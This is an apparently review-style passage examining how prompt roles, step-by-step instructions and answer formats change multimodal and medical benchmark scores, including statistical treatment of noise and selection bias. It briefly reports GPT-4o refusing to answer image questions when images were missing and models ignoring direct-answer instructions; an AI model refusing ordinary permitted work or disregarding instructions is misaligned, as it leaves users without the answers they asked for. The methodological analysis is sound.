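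In both models, an instruction about format, not the words "think step by step", produced nearly all of the gain. Better answer extraction is unlikely to explain this. A second model read the replies that the pattern search missed, and in a manual check of GPT-4o's replies on MMStar, the extracted letter matched the one a person would infer 99.3% of the time. More likely, the models wrote out their reasoning when the prompt allowed it.

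The results by subject partly support this. Averaged across models, scores moved most in electronics, followed by accounting, public health, finance, and energy and power. Many questions in these subjects involve calculation, where written steps help most. Clinical medicine and biology were among the most stable subjects, but so was architecture and engineering, which also involves calculation.

The prompt also changes how the models rank. InternVL2.5-38B leads both proprietary models with the simplest prompt but trails both by more than seven points with the step-by-step prompt. The three models' trimmed means are within one point of each other.

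Ismithdeen and colleagues attribute the wider swings of the proprietary models to their closer attention to instructions. Part of the difference comes from the experiment, because many of the prompts ended differently for open and proprietary models. The open models usually had to reply with only the answer's letter, while the proprietary models received several formats, some of which left room for reasoning. But a difference remains across the five answer-format prompts, which all the models received. On those, GPT-4o's scores varied by 13.5 points and InternVL2.5-38B's by 3.0.

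### Roles in *Promptception*

The expert role in the study is a "renowned Computer Vision Professor", and the user is a student who depends on the professor for accurate answers. The researchers conclude that positive roles do not improve accuracy. GPT-4o scored 60.6% with the professor prompt and 53.5% with the simplest prompt, but the role may not explain the difference, because the two prompts also ask for the answer in different ways. With no role, GPT-4o reached 61.3% when the prompt asked for "Answer:" and the letter.

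According to the published list of prompts, the professor prompt for proprietary models ended with an instruction to give the answer on the last line. With the same ending but no role, GPT-4o scored 66.2% and Gemini 65.8%, so the role appears to have lowered their scores by 5.6 and 10.3 points. The losses on MMStar were almost the same, at 5.4 and 10.3 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

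Pretending to be a professor probably does not make these models worse at the questions themselves. In that role, they may have answered immediately, although they had room to reason first. Another prompt with the same ending asked for a technical explanation suited to an expert, and GPT-4o scored only 57.4% with it, which suggests that the model wrote out little reasoning there either. The prompts the researchers ran may also have differed from the published list. Reply lengths would help to settle this, but *Promptception* does not report them.

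For open models, the matching control is the letter-only prompt. All six models tested on MMMU-Pro scored lower with the professor role, by 0.4 to 4.8 points. Most of these drops are individually small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that the role helped any of the six.

The careless-student role had a much larger effect. The prompt describes a student who overlooks visual details and rushes to an answer. It cut accuracy by about half on average across the proprietary models and the benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-4o lost about a quarter of its baseline accuracy and Gemini lost more than two-thirds.

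Gemini's 18.3% is well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Some of its replies may have been unreadable, which the researchers count as wrong. Otherwise, Gemini must have been avoiding correct answers, which requires some ability to recognize them. The drop is therefore evidence that the model follows the role, not that the role removed its knowledge. LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored 43.1% with both the careless student prompt and the simplest prompt.

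In the study's cleanest test of a role, the researchers took four other prompts that describe the model as "an advanced multimodal AI assistant specializing in analyzing visual content" and removed only that description. On MMStar, the scores of GPT-4o and InternVL2.5-8B changed by at most 0.5 points, sometimes up and sometimes down. The role made little difference here, but it is mild and general, so the test does not rule out an effect from a specialist role.

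### A step-by-step prompt without room for the steps

Ismithdeen and colleagues also conclude that step-by-step reasoning does not help open models. However, the sample prompt for that test includes both "Think step by step before answering" and an instruction to respond only with the answer letter, so an ordinary model that obeys the second instruction cannot write any steps.

The prompt list gives two endings for this prompt. Open models got the letter-only ending, and proprietary models got the one that asks for "Answer:" on the last line. The results are consistent with this split. Some of the smaller open models failed on a related reasoning prompt by copying the placeholder "$LETTER" from the letter-only ending. On a short prompt that also had two endings, GPT-4o scored 61.1%, close to its 61.3% with the "Answer:" format and far from its 52.7% with the letter alone.

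The comparison for open models therefore tests the effect of a prompt that mentions reasoning but leaves no room for it. As one would expect, scores changed little. Compared with the letter-only prompt, the step-by-step request changed the MMMU-Pro scores of five of the six open models by less than one point. The sixth, MiniCPM-V 2.6, lost 2.2 points.

The answer-format prompts provide better evidence because open models also received the last-line version. All six scored 0.4 to 3.5 points lower on MMMU-Pro when the "Answer:" line had to come last than when the prompt simply asked for that format. On MMStar, six of eight scored lower. So room to reason did not help these models, and Yue and colleagues likewise found that some open models scored lower with a proper chain-of-thought prompt. But the last-line prompt never asks for reasoning, and a small model may not reason before answering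 unless told to. A fair test would use a prompt that asks for the steps and leaves space for them, which the open models in this study never received.

### How much of the movement is chance

A benchmark contains a limited number of questions, and a different set of equally good questions would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger imaginary pool. The standard error is the typical size of the variation between such samples. For n independent questions marked right or wrong and an accuracy of p, it is

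SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

An accuracy of 55% on 1,730 questions has a standard error of 1.2 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 52.7% to 57.3%. GPT-4o and Gemini answered only 100 of the MVBench questions, so the standard error of their scores is about 5 points. Most of the differences between their video scores could be due to chance.

If an evaluator tested two prompts on separate sets of 1,730 questions, both scores would have this error, and the standard error of their difference would be about 1.7 points. Testing both prompts on the same questions is more precise, because a question that is hard under one prompt is usually hard under the other. Miller recommends a paired comparison, which calculates the standard error from the score differences on each question.

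Suppose a new prompt corrects 150 answers and spoils 110. The gain is 40 questions out of 1,730, or 2.3 points. A corrected answer counts as +1, a spoiled one as −1 and each of the other 1,470 as 0, which gives

SE = √( 150 + 110 − (150 − 110)²/1,730 ) / 1,730 ≈ 0.9 points

The 95% interval for the gain runs from about 0.5 to 4.1 points, so the new prompt is probably better. Without pairing, it would run from −1.0 to 5.6, and the same result would be inconclusive.

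This calculation requires knowing how many answers changed, which two published scores do not show. If the prompt had corrected 240 answers and made 200 others wrong, the gain would still be 2.3 points, but its standard error would be 1.2 and the interval would include zero. Such turnover is common. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) cites several studies in which paraphrasing a question changed individual answers while overall accuracy and rough rankings stayed stable. *The Wording Effect* (2026) tested eight models on three benchmarks and found that rewording the problems made correct answers wrong more often than it made wrong answers correct.

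Random changes in answers between prompts could alone explain the narrow spread in LLaVA-OneVision-7B's scores. If about 12% of its answers differed between any two prompts, and no prompt were truly better than another, the highest and lowest of 59 scores would typically be about 2.7 points apart, which is the spread the researchers observed. Chance cannot explain GPT-4o's 13-point gain with step-by-step reasoning, because the gain is many times its standard error.

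It also doesn't explain why InternVL2.5-1B, the smallest open model, scored 37.1% on MMMU-Pro with one letter-only prompt and 31.4% with another. As published, the two prompts differ only in whether the placeholder is in single or double quotation marks. InternVL2.5-38B scored 59.5% with both.

Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces only the noise from variable replies. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty is evenly spread, two replies per question cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, four cut it by half, and no number could cut it by more than two-thirds. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that averaging combined with pairing can detect differences several times smaller than a simple comparison can.

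*Promptception* instead sets the temperature of the proprietary models to 0, so that a model always gives its most likely reply. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. Suppose a model answers with a single letter and is choosing between the right option and one wrong one. At its normal temperature, it answers correctly 51% of the time, and 49% of the time after a small change of wording. At temperature 0, the same change takes it from always right to always wrong. These flips partly cancel out across many questions, but they make individual answers look more sensitive to wording than they are at normal settings.

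### Smaller shifts in other studies

Some studies find smaller swings than GPT-4o's. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested models with twelve prompt templates and traced much of their apparent sensitivity to wording to the scoring method. Rigid answer matching and probability scoring often missed correct answers that were phrased differently. When a language model judged the answers instead, scores varied much less between prompts and model rankings were more consistent.

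Scores for newer multimodal models also changed little in two studies. *MMPCBench* (2026), which tests whether models notice flaws in their inputs without being asked, compared an ordinary, a formal and a concise prompt on 300 samples. Gemini 3 Pro's score shifted most, by 2.9 points, and the ranking of the three models stayed the same. The standard error of a single accuracy score on 300 samples can also be as large as 2.9 points, so these shifts may be mostly noise. In *I Came, I Saw, I Explained* (2026), a study of figurative meaning in memes, scores from two prompting set-ups differed by at most 4%, and neither set-up was consistently better.

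*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compared no added prompt, an expert role and a constrained format on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. None of the eight models showed a significant overall difference between the three. The strongest models were already right 97% to 99% of the time, so no prompt could have helped them much. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that scores were more sensitive to wording. Typing errors alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's MMLU score by about 2%, and scores varied enough between prompts to change the order of models on a leaderboard.

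These studies mostly varied the phrasing, the layout or the strictness of the format. *Promptception* found its largest gains when a prompt let an ordinary model reason before answering. Rewording that doesn't affect what the model does before it answers seems to change strong models' scores by a few points at most, but that is still enough to matter when two models have similar scores.

### Why the best of several prompts looks too good

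Reporting only the best score from several prompts can overstate accuracy, even if every score is measured honestly. This selection effect, which statisticians call the winner's curse, applies to any change in wording, not just to role prompts. Suppose an evaluator tries ten equally good prompts, and each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the highest score will be about 1.5 points above that prompt's true accuracy.

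*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a general formula, derived for AI systems that test several changes to themselves and keep the best. If the candidates have no error in common, the average overstatement is

Overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between the candidates, and κ is the average highest value among K random draws from a standard normal distribution. κ is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.54 for ten and about 2.3 for 59. When the prompts are equally good, h² is 0, so with ten prompts and 1 point of noise the formula gives the 1.5 points above.

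If the prompts differ in true accuracy, part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose the true accuracies and the measurement noise each have a standard deviation of 1 point. Then σ, the standard deviation of the measured scores, is 1.41 points, and h², the share of their variance that comes from true differences, is 0.5. The highest-scoring of ten prompts will on average measure 2.2 points above the mean of the ten, with 1.1 points due to higher true accuracy and 1.1 due to luck.

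Noise here means only the luck that is specific to each prompt. An easy set of questions raises every prompt's score, so it doesn't affect which prompt the evaluator chooses. The 1.2-point standard error of a single score includes this shared luck and is therefore too large to use here. In the earlier example, the paired standard error of 0.9 points implies about 0.66 points of separate noise for each prompt. The best of ten equally good prompts would then appear about 1 point better than it is. Under the same assumptions, MMMU-Pro's rule of reporting the higher of two scores would add about 0.4 points.

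An evaluator who keeps a new prompt only if the score goes up can be misled even when testing just one. Suppose the prompt lowers accuracy by 1 point, and the measured change has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. The prompt will appear to help about 16% of the time. In those cases, the measured change will be 1.5 points higher than the true one on average, so the evaluator will keep a harmful prompt that appears to raise accuracy by about half a point.

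### Choosing and scoring on different questions

As with roles, the evaluator can fix this by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and scoring it on another, because luck on the first set does not carry over to the second. The chosen prompt's average score over many possible second sets equals its true accuracy, however many prompts the evaluator tried.

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that the reason for this split differs from the usual one in machine learning. Developers normally keep test data separate so that a model cannot learn the answers during training. Trying out prompts does not train the model, but the evaluator still needs separate questions because the bias comes from their choice of prompt.

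The split makes the score somewhat less precise. If an evaluator uses half of MMMU-Pro's 1,730 questions to choose a prompt, 865 remain for scoring, and the standard error at 55% accuracy rises from 1.2 to 1.7 points. The choice of prompt also becomes less reliable because it is based on fewer questions. To recover some of the precision, the evaluator can swap the halves, repeat the process and average the two scores. If the two halves lead to different prompts, the average measures how well the model does with this way of choosing a prompt rather than with one particular prompt.

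*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) tests a method of this kind, SIREN, which repeats the split many times. The test used prompts found by DSPy, a tool that searches for good prompts automatically, on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro. Across four search budgets, SIREN's average error was between −0.09 and −0.03 points. PromptEval, which estimates the scores of many prompts from a fraction of the possible tests, was about 8 points too low when it used 5% of those tests. When it used most of them, its estimate approached the winning prompt's score on the data used to choose it, which was too high.

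A statistical correction can reduce the effect of luck without setting questions aside. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) applies one to leaderboards, where the top model benefits from luck in the same way as the top prompt. The correction estimates this bias by repeatedly resampling the tasks. To test it, the researchers split each benchmark's tasks in half 200 times, ranked the models on one half and scored them on the other. The correction removed most of the bias.

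A separate scoring set prevents bias only if the evaluator doesn't use it to choose the prompt. If the evaluator sees a disappointing score on that set, rewrites the prompt and tries again, the set is now influencing the choice and the bias returns.

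## Does giving every model the same prompt isolate the gain in capability?

An evaluator who picks the best of several prompts for each model risks rewarding luck. The evaluator can instead fix one prompt in advance and give it to every model, so that any difference in score seems to come from the models alone. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) relied on this argument when they compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o in *Capabilities of GPT-5 on Multimodal Medical Reasoning*, writing that their design "isolates the contribution of the model upgrade itself" from prompt engineering.

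### One conversation for every model

The researchers at Emory University used the prompting procedure that comes with MedXpertQA. The system message describes the model as "a helpful medical assistant". The first user message includes an instruction to think step by step, and the second reads "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is", which the model completes with an option.

The role mentions a field and a helpful attitude but doesn't mention expertise, so it is closer to "helpful assistant" than to "world-class expert". Even strong expert roles changed accuracy little in controlled tests, so the step-by-step instruction is more likely than the role to affect accuracy here. The last message prompts every model for a letter at the same point, which should reduce how many replies the scoring program can't read.

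On MedXpertQA's multimodal part, the results were as follows.

| | Reasoning questions | Understanding questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.99% | 74.37% |
| GPT-5-mini | 60.51% | 61.37% |
| GPT-5-nano | 45.44% | 45.85% |
| GPT-4o | 40.73% | 48.19% |
| Pre-licensed experts | 45.76% | 44.97% |

GPT-5 scored 29.26 points higher than GPT-4o on reasoning and 26.18 points higher on understanding. With 2,000 questions, gaps that large cannot be due to chance. Wang and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 surpasses trained medical professionals, but the "pre-licensed experts" in their comparison were trainees who had not yet taken their licensing exams.

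On 251 yes/no questions from VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images, the gap between GPT-5 (70.92%) and GPT-4o (69.91%) shrank to about one percentage point. The smaller GPT-5-mini scored higher than both, at 74.90%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the smaller model may have overfitted to the dataset, or that GPT-5 answered more cautiously.

A simpler possibility is that someone mixed up two labels. The same group ran a second study, Hu, Eidex and colleagues (2025), *Benchmarking GPT-5 for Zero-Shot Multimodal Medical Reasoning in Radiology and Radiation Oncology*, in which the models played a diagnostic radiologist and answered without written reasoning. It reports the same four VQA-RAD scores to two decimal places, but gives 74.90% to GPT-5 and 70.92% to GPT-5-mini. Two such different prompts are very unlikely to produce identical scores. More likely, both papers report one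 set of results, and one paper swaps two labels. It is therefore unclear which model scored higher and which prompt produced the scores, though the two models differ by only ten questions.

### What one prompt cannot show

Let A(m, p) be the accuracy of model m with prompt p. Call the shared prompt s, and let n be a neutral prompt, such as the question and options with no role and no request for reasoning. A model's gain from the shared prompt is

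gain(m) = A(m, s) − A(m, n)

The gap that Wang and colleagues observed then splits into two parts:

A(GPT-5, s) − A(GPT-4o, s) = [A(GPT-5, n) − A(GPT-4o, n)] + [gain(GPT-5) − gain(GPT-4o)]

The first bracket is the gap between the two models under the neutral prompt. The second is the difference in how much the two models gain from the shared prompt. This is the interaction from the two-by-two test, with the model in place of the role. A shared prompt isolates the effect of the upgrade only if the second bracket is zero.

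Wang and colleagues ran only one prompt, so they measured the 29-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-4o on the reasoning questions under that prompt. They did not measure the gap under a neutral prompt or how much their prompt changed each model's accuracy. If the prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 6 points and did not affect GPT-5's, the neutral gap would be about 35 points. If it instead lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 6 points, the neutral gap would be about 23.

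The same prompt can change one model's score much more than another's. Wu and colleagues tested two medical models with 7 billion parameters on SLAKE, another set of questions about medical images. With direct answers, Hulu-Med scored 87.4% and Lingshu 82.0%. With step-by-step reasoning, Hulu-Med fell to 63.2% and Lingshu to 75.8%. Hulu-Med's lead of 5.4 points became a deficit of 12.5 because it lost 17.9 points more than Lingshu did. The order reversed even though both models received the same prompt in each comparison. Some of the loss may come from the different answer formats in the two conditions, but using the same prompt for both models does not remove that problem.

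Larger models also differ in how they respond to step-by-step prompts. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft Research study of medical benchmarks, tested these prompts on about 100 questions from VQA-RAD and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Accuracy fell in every model tested except o4-mini, which gained 2 to 5 points.

An obvious reason for GPT-5 and GPT-4o to respond differently is that GPT-4o is not a reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), the version of GPT-5 that developers use is a reasoning model, and its reasoning is hidden from the user. Its reasoning effort is medium unless the developer changes it, and Wang and colleagues do not state a setting. Giving both models the same prompt therefore did not give them the same opportunity to reason.

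It is hard to predict which model a neutral prompt favors. Without a request to reason step by step, GPT-4o might do worse on long clinical cases, which would widen the gap. But written reasoning often lowers ordinary models' accuracy on medical images, and where it does, a neutral prompt would narrow the gap.

The shared prompt also goes against OpenAI's advice for its earlier reasoning models. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* says that these models and its GPT models "require different prompts", and The Decoder's *Boomer prompts don't work with its new reasoning models, OpenAI says* reports that OpenAI specifically warned against "think step by step". Even two reasoning models can respond differently to the same prompt. On a coding benchmark, OpenAI gave GPT-5 a short prompt that stressed thorough checking of its solutions, and found that the same prompt did not help o3.

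### A reply that begins with its answer

Wang and colleagues print in full one of GPT-5's replies, about a 45-year-old man with pancreatitis who has been vomiting repeatedly. He now has blood in his vomit and a crackling sensation under the skin above his breastbone. The right next step is a Gastrografin swallow, in which the patient drinks a contrast liquid that can reveal a tear in the esophagus.

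GPT-5's reply begins with "Answer: E) Gastrografin swallow", then gives the reasons and explains why each of the other four options is wrong. Since this reasoning comes after the answer, GPT-5 must have chosen the option earlier, either in its hidden reasoning or as soon as it began to reply. In the procedure Wang and colleagues describe, the rationale is supposed to come first, in a reply written "without committing to an option". Here, the second message only made GPT-5 repeat its choice.

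The visible steps in this reply explained an answer GPT-5 had already given, so they are not evidence that a step-by-step prompt made it more accurate. The instruction could still have changed the hidden reasoning, and we can't tell from one reply how often GPT-5 answers first.

The researchers also present this case as an example of combining an image with text. However, the reply bases its diagnosis on the crackling and the bloody vomit, which are both in the written description. The reply mentions the scan only as "CT changes" that support pancreatitis. A model might well have reached the same answer without the scan.

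### Why most of the lead is probably real

A shared prompt removes one source of unfairness. If an evaluator writes a careful prompt for a new model and a careless one for its predecessor, the new model can score higher even if it is no more capable. Using the same prompt for both prevents this. It also avoids the problem in MMMU-Pro's published ranking, where two models' scores may come from different prompts.

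The size of GPT-5's lead over GPT-4o also supports the researchers' case. On both kinds of question, the lead is more than twice the largest gain from step-by-step prompting that Yue and colleagues highlight on MMMU-Pro, which is 12.3 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For the prompt to explain the whole lead, it would have to raise GPT-5's score by 26 to 29 points more than GPT-4o's, a bigger difference than even the one between Hulu-Med and Lingshu.

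GPT-5 also leads when the prompt rules out visible reasoning. Gu and colleagues told the models to reply with only the chosen option, and GPT-5 beat GPT-4o by 14.0 points on questions from NEJM and by 16.7 on questions from another medical journal, JAMA. In the Emory group's radiology study, GPT-5 led by 11.4 points on SLAKE with direct answers. Its lead therefore does not depend on one particular prompt, but these gaps do not isolate capability either, because a direct-answer prompt stops only GPT-4o from reasoning.

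GPT-5's lead over GPT-4o is more certain than its size of 29 points, partly because the two models may not have been tested under exactly the same protocol. GPT-4o's scores on both the text and the multimodal questions match, to two decimal places, those that Zuo and colleagues published with the benchmark seven months earlier. The overall multimodal scores are also averaged differently. GPT-4o's 42.80% gives more weight to the larger category, as in the original paper, while GPT-5's 72.18% is a plain average of the two categories. With the same weighting, GPT-5 would score about 71.2%.

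Wang and colleagues therefore seem to have copied GPT-4o's results instead of rerunning the model. The prompt wording was the same, but other settings probably differed, because Zuo and colleagues set each model to always output its most likely next token where possible, and OpenAI does not offer that setting for GPT-5.

The choice of questions may also have put GPT-4o at a disadvantage. Zuo and colleagues screened candidate questions for difficulty using models that included an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and they kept questions that every screening model got wrong. The comparison used a November 2024 version, which probably shares many of the same weaknesses. Selecting questions this way would lower GPT-4o's score and widen the gap under any prompt, though nobody has measured by how much.

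The earlier reasoning model o1 scored 56.3% on a tenth of the multimodal questions, 13.5 points above GPT-4o's score on the full set. That gap is almost half of GPT-5's lead over GPT-4o. With only about 200 questions, o1's score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and o1 differs from GPT-4o in more than its reasoning. But the result suggests that training models to reason accounts for a good part of the gain.

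Whether the gain from hidden reasoning counts as part of the "model upgrade" depends on the purpose of the comparison. A hospital choosing between GPT-4o and GPT-5 should count it, because the hidden reasoning comes with GPT-5. A researcher who wants to know whether GPT-5 reads scans better than GPT-4o needs to separate it out.

### The same prompt on more kinds of image

In March 2026, Florea, Wang and colleagues in the Emory group extended the comparison to fourteen datasets in *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner*. They used the same two-message prompt, repeated the earlier MedXpertQA scores and again wrote that the design isolates the effect of the model. The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-4o varied widely.

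| Task | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | GPT-5's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading mammograms on a standard scale (CBIS-DDSM) | 69.3% | 28.4% | +40.9 |
| Judging breast density (EMBED) | 56.8% | 24.3% | +32.5 |
| Answering questions on pathology images (PathVQA) | 70.9% | 69.0% | +1.9 |
| Answering questions on brain tumor scans (glioma) | 46.3% | 49.8% | −3.5 |
| Answering questions on blood cells | 75.2% | 80.0% | −4.8 |
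| Identifying abnormalities in mammograms (CMMD) | 32.3% | 38.5% | −6.2 |

The upgrade therefore has no single gain that testing with a shared prompt could isolate. The lead in breast density also shows why a second prompt would help. The researchers sampled equal numbers of questions for each of the four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%, and GPT-4o did no better. It may be unable to judge density from a mammogram, or it may do so badly only when it has to write about the image first. Testing it again with a prompt that asks for only the answer could distinguish these explanations.

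Florea and colleagues acknowledge that prompt engineering, among other methods, might close the gap for smaller models or extend GPT-5's lead. This means the second bracket of the equation is unknown, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the design isolates the model's contribution.

### Medical scores without the images

A model could also lead on a multimodal benchmark by making better use of the text. Gu and colleagues tested this by removing the images from 743 NEJM questions and 1,141 JAMA questions.

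| Model | NEJM, with images | NEJM, text only | JAMA, with images | JAMA, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.89% | 67.56% | 86.59% | 82.91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.95% | 65.01% | 84.84% | 74.93% |
| o3 | 80.89% | 67.03% | 84.75% | 82.65% |
| o4-mini | 75.91% | 66.49% | 80.46% | 78.44% |
| GPT-4o | 66.90% | 37.28% | 69.94% | 68.89% |

GPT-5 without the images did about as well on NEJM as GPT-4o did with them, and much better on JAMA. When neither model had the images, GPT-5's lead on JAMA fell only from 16.7 points to 14.0. This lead seems to come mainly from medical knowledge, reasoning about the text or familiarity with the questions, and much less from reading images.

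MedXpertQA shows a similar pattern. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave newer models its multimodal questions without the images and didn't mention that they were missing. GPT-5.1 answered 877 of the 2,000 correctly, or 43.9%, slightly more than GPT-4o's 42.8% with the images. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 49.2%, above the trainees' 45.5%. The prompts differed from the Emory group's. They told the models to act as an expert medical professional, and the system message named the benchmark, which raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy in a separate test.

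GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% with the images. Asadi and colleagues then removed every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro had answered correctly without its images. On the remaining 514, GPT-5.1 scored 41.1% with images, about twice the 20% expected from guessing, so the images did help. Some of the fall from 65.5% occurred because the filter also removed easy questions and ones the models had guessed correctly.

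Even the score without images depends on the prompt. When the researchers added a sentence telling GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asking for a best guess, its accuracy fell on MedXpertQA, MMMU-Pro and a microscopy benchmark, although it had the same information in both conditions.

### Altered questions

Gu and colleagues also selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. In one test, they changed the order of the options. In another, they replaced the wrong options with unrelated ones from other questions. Random guessing would score 20% in every version.

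| Version of the questions | GPT-5, with image | GPT-5, text only | GPT-4o, with image | GPT-4o, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.3% | 37.7% | 46.3% | 3.4% |
| Options reordered | 70.9% | 32.0% | 46.9% | 0.6% |
| All four wrong options replaced | 90.9% | 20.0% | 84.0% | 2.3% |

GPT-4o's text-only scores are low because it usually refused to answer when the image was missing, and refusals count as errors. GPT-5's 34-point lead on the original questions without images therefore mostly reflects its willingness to guess.

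When the options were reordered, GPT-5 lost ten questions out of 175 without the image and gained eight with it. Both changes could be noise, though the researchers treat the effect of reordering as a sign that models rely on the position of the options. Replacing the wrong options had a much clearer effect. GPT-5's text-only accuracy fell to the level of guessing, so the original options must have helped it find the answer without the image. It may have learned which questions, options and answers go together, since many of these questions are available online. With the image, unrelated options made the test easier for both models and cut GPT-5's lead from 20 points to about 7.

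In the last of these tests, the researchers kept the text of 40 questions but replaced each image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, while GPT-4o's rose from 36.7% to 41.7%, so GPT-5's lead shrank from about 47 points to 10.

Gu and colleagues conclude that the models depend on learned links between particular images and answers, but acknowledge that the new images may be harder to interpret. GPT-4o's result is some evidence against this second explanation, although GPT-4o started with lower accuracy and 40 questions is a small sample. If some of the original cases were in GPT-5's training data, part of its lead on those cases came from recognizing them.

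## Do these prompts still matter for models that reason by default?

Telling a reasoning model to "think step by step" may only ask for what it would do anyway, as seems to have happened in GPT-5's reply about the patient with pancreatitis. How long the model may think is now the larger choice, and evaluators often control it through the reasoning effort setting.

In the Wharton study of roles, no expert role reliably improved the accuracy of any of the three reasoning models included. A role could in principle have helped, since training a model to reason does not also give it an expert role.

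### "Think step by step" in eight models

An earlier paper from the same laboratory, *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), tested the step-by-step instruction on eight models. Five were non-reasoning models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro), and three were reasoning models (o3-mini, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash). Each model answered the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond 25 times under each of three prompts. One prompt told the model to answer "without any explanation or thinking", another said only "Think step by step", and the third added no instruction and left the format to the model.

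The step-by-step prompt raised the ordinary models' average accuracy compared with the direct prompt. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained most, at 13.5 points, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 11.7. GPT-4o-mini gained least, and its 4.4-point gain was not statistically significant. Among the reasoning models, o3-mini gained 2.9 points and o4-mini 3.1, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3. Each of the reasoning models' changes is equivalent to about six questions out of 198.

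The instruction also made the models slower. Ordinary models took 35% to 600% longer, which added about 5 to 15 seconds per request. Reasoning models took only 20% to 80% longer, but they were slower to begin with, so this added 10 to 20 seconds, and their accuracy improved much less than that of ordinary models.

When the third prompt let ordinary models choose how to answer, many wrote a short line of reasoning first. Part of the apparent benefit of "think step by step" therefore comes from comparing it with a direct prompt, which lowers accuracy by stopping models from doing this.

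Meincke and colleagues asked each question 25 times, so they could also measure the share of questions that a model answered correctly every time. With the step-by-step prompt, this share rose by 10.1 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and did not change significantly for GPT-4o. It fell for the other three models that don't reason by default, most of all for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which dropped 17.2 points, or 34 questions. It also fell by 13.1 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which does reason by default.

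Average accuracy and consistency can move in opposite directions. Suppose a test has two questions, each asked 25 times. With the direct prompt, a model always gets the first right and the second wrong, so its average is 50%. With the step-by-step prompt, it gets the first right 24 times and the second 15 times. The average rises to 78%, but the model no longer answers either question correctly every time.

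A model with a 98% chance of answering a question correctly would meet the all-25 standard only about 60% of the time. A headline score is normally an average, so it would show the gain but not the new errors on easy questions. Those errors matter to someone who will ask a question once and act on the answer.

### When the direct answer already contains reasoning

Because a reasoning model can think under both of the Wharton prompts, the small gains for o3-mini and o4-mini show how little the instruction adds, but they don't measure how much the reasoning itself helps.

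A similar problem affects models whose reasoning mode is off. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of getting a direct answer. For a requested answer, they asked the model to give only its final answer. For a forced answer, they wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cut the reply off after 16 more tokens, which left no room for reasoning.

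Many models did not comply with the request. The researchers tested 29 open-weight models of up to 35 billion parameters on text questions in mathematics, logic and language. On grade-school mathematics, 43% of the requested answers ran past 16 tokens, and about a third still did when the prompt forbade any working "under any circumstances". A judge model found a real step toward the answer in 63% of the long replies on that benchmark. Most of the rest only added text, such as a restatement of the question.

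These replies make the measured gain from chain-of-thought (CoT) too small. Let C be a model's accuracy with CoT, F its accuracy when forced to answer directly, and w the share of its requested answers that are long. If the long answers are as accurate as CoT answers and the short ones as accurate as forced answers, the accuracy of the requested answers is

R = wC + (1 − w)F

and the gain measured against them is

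C − R = (1 − w)(C − F)

Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model, was tested on 398 competition mathematics questions with its reasoning mode off. It scored 16.0 points higher with CoT than with forced answers, but only 2.7 points higher than with requested answers. It gave long replies to 79% of the requests, so the formula predicts a gain of 0.21 × 16.0, or 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7.

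Changing the baseline also reversed which model appeared to gain more in about one pair of models in five. The formula did not help on HotpotQA, where answers are often long names and CoT added little. Forcing an answer can also disrupt a model in ways unrelated to reasoning, so 16.0 does not measure the value of reasoning alone.

Ariel and colleagues used no images, but the direct prompts in the image studies are also requests that a model may not follow. If an ordinary model wrote out some working despite MMMU-Pro's direct prompt, its measured gain from CoT would be too small. The problem is harder to avoid with the newest models because the current flagships of three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off. An evaluator therefore cannot get a true no-reasoning score from them just by changing a setting.

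### What trained reasoning adds on image questions

Researchers can measure the value of the reasoning itself by comparing a reasoning model with the ordinary model it came from. Jin and colleagues did this for five open-weight models and one commercial model on their twelve kinds of image task. The open models improved only slightly on average. The researchers suggest that developers had trained them mainly on mathematics problems with checkable answers, which did little for other kinds of reasoning.

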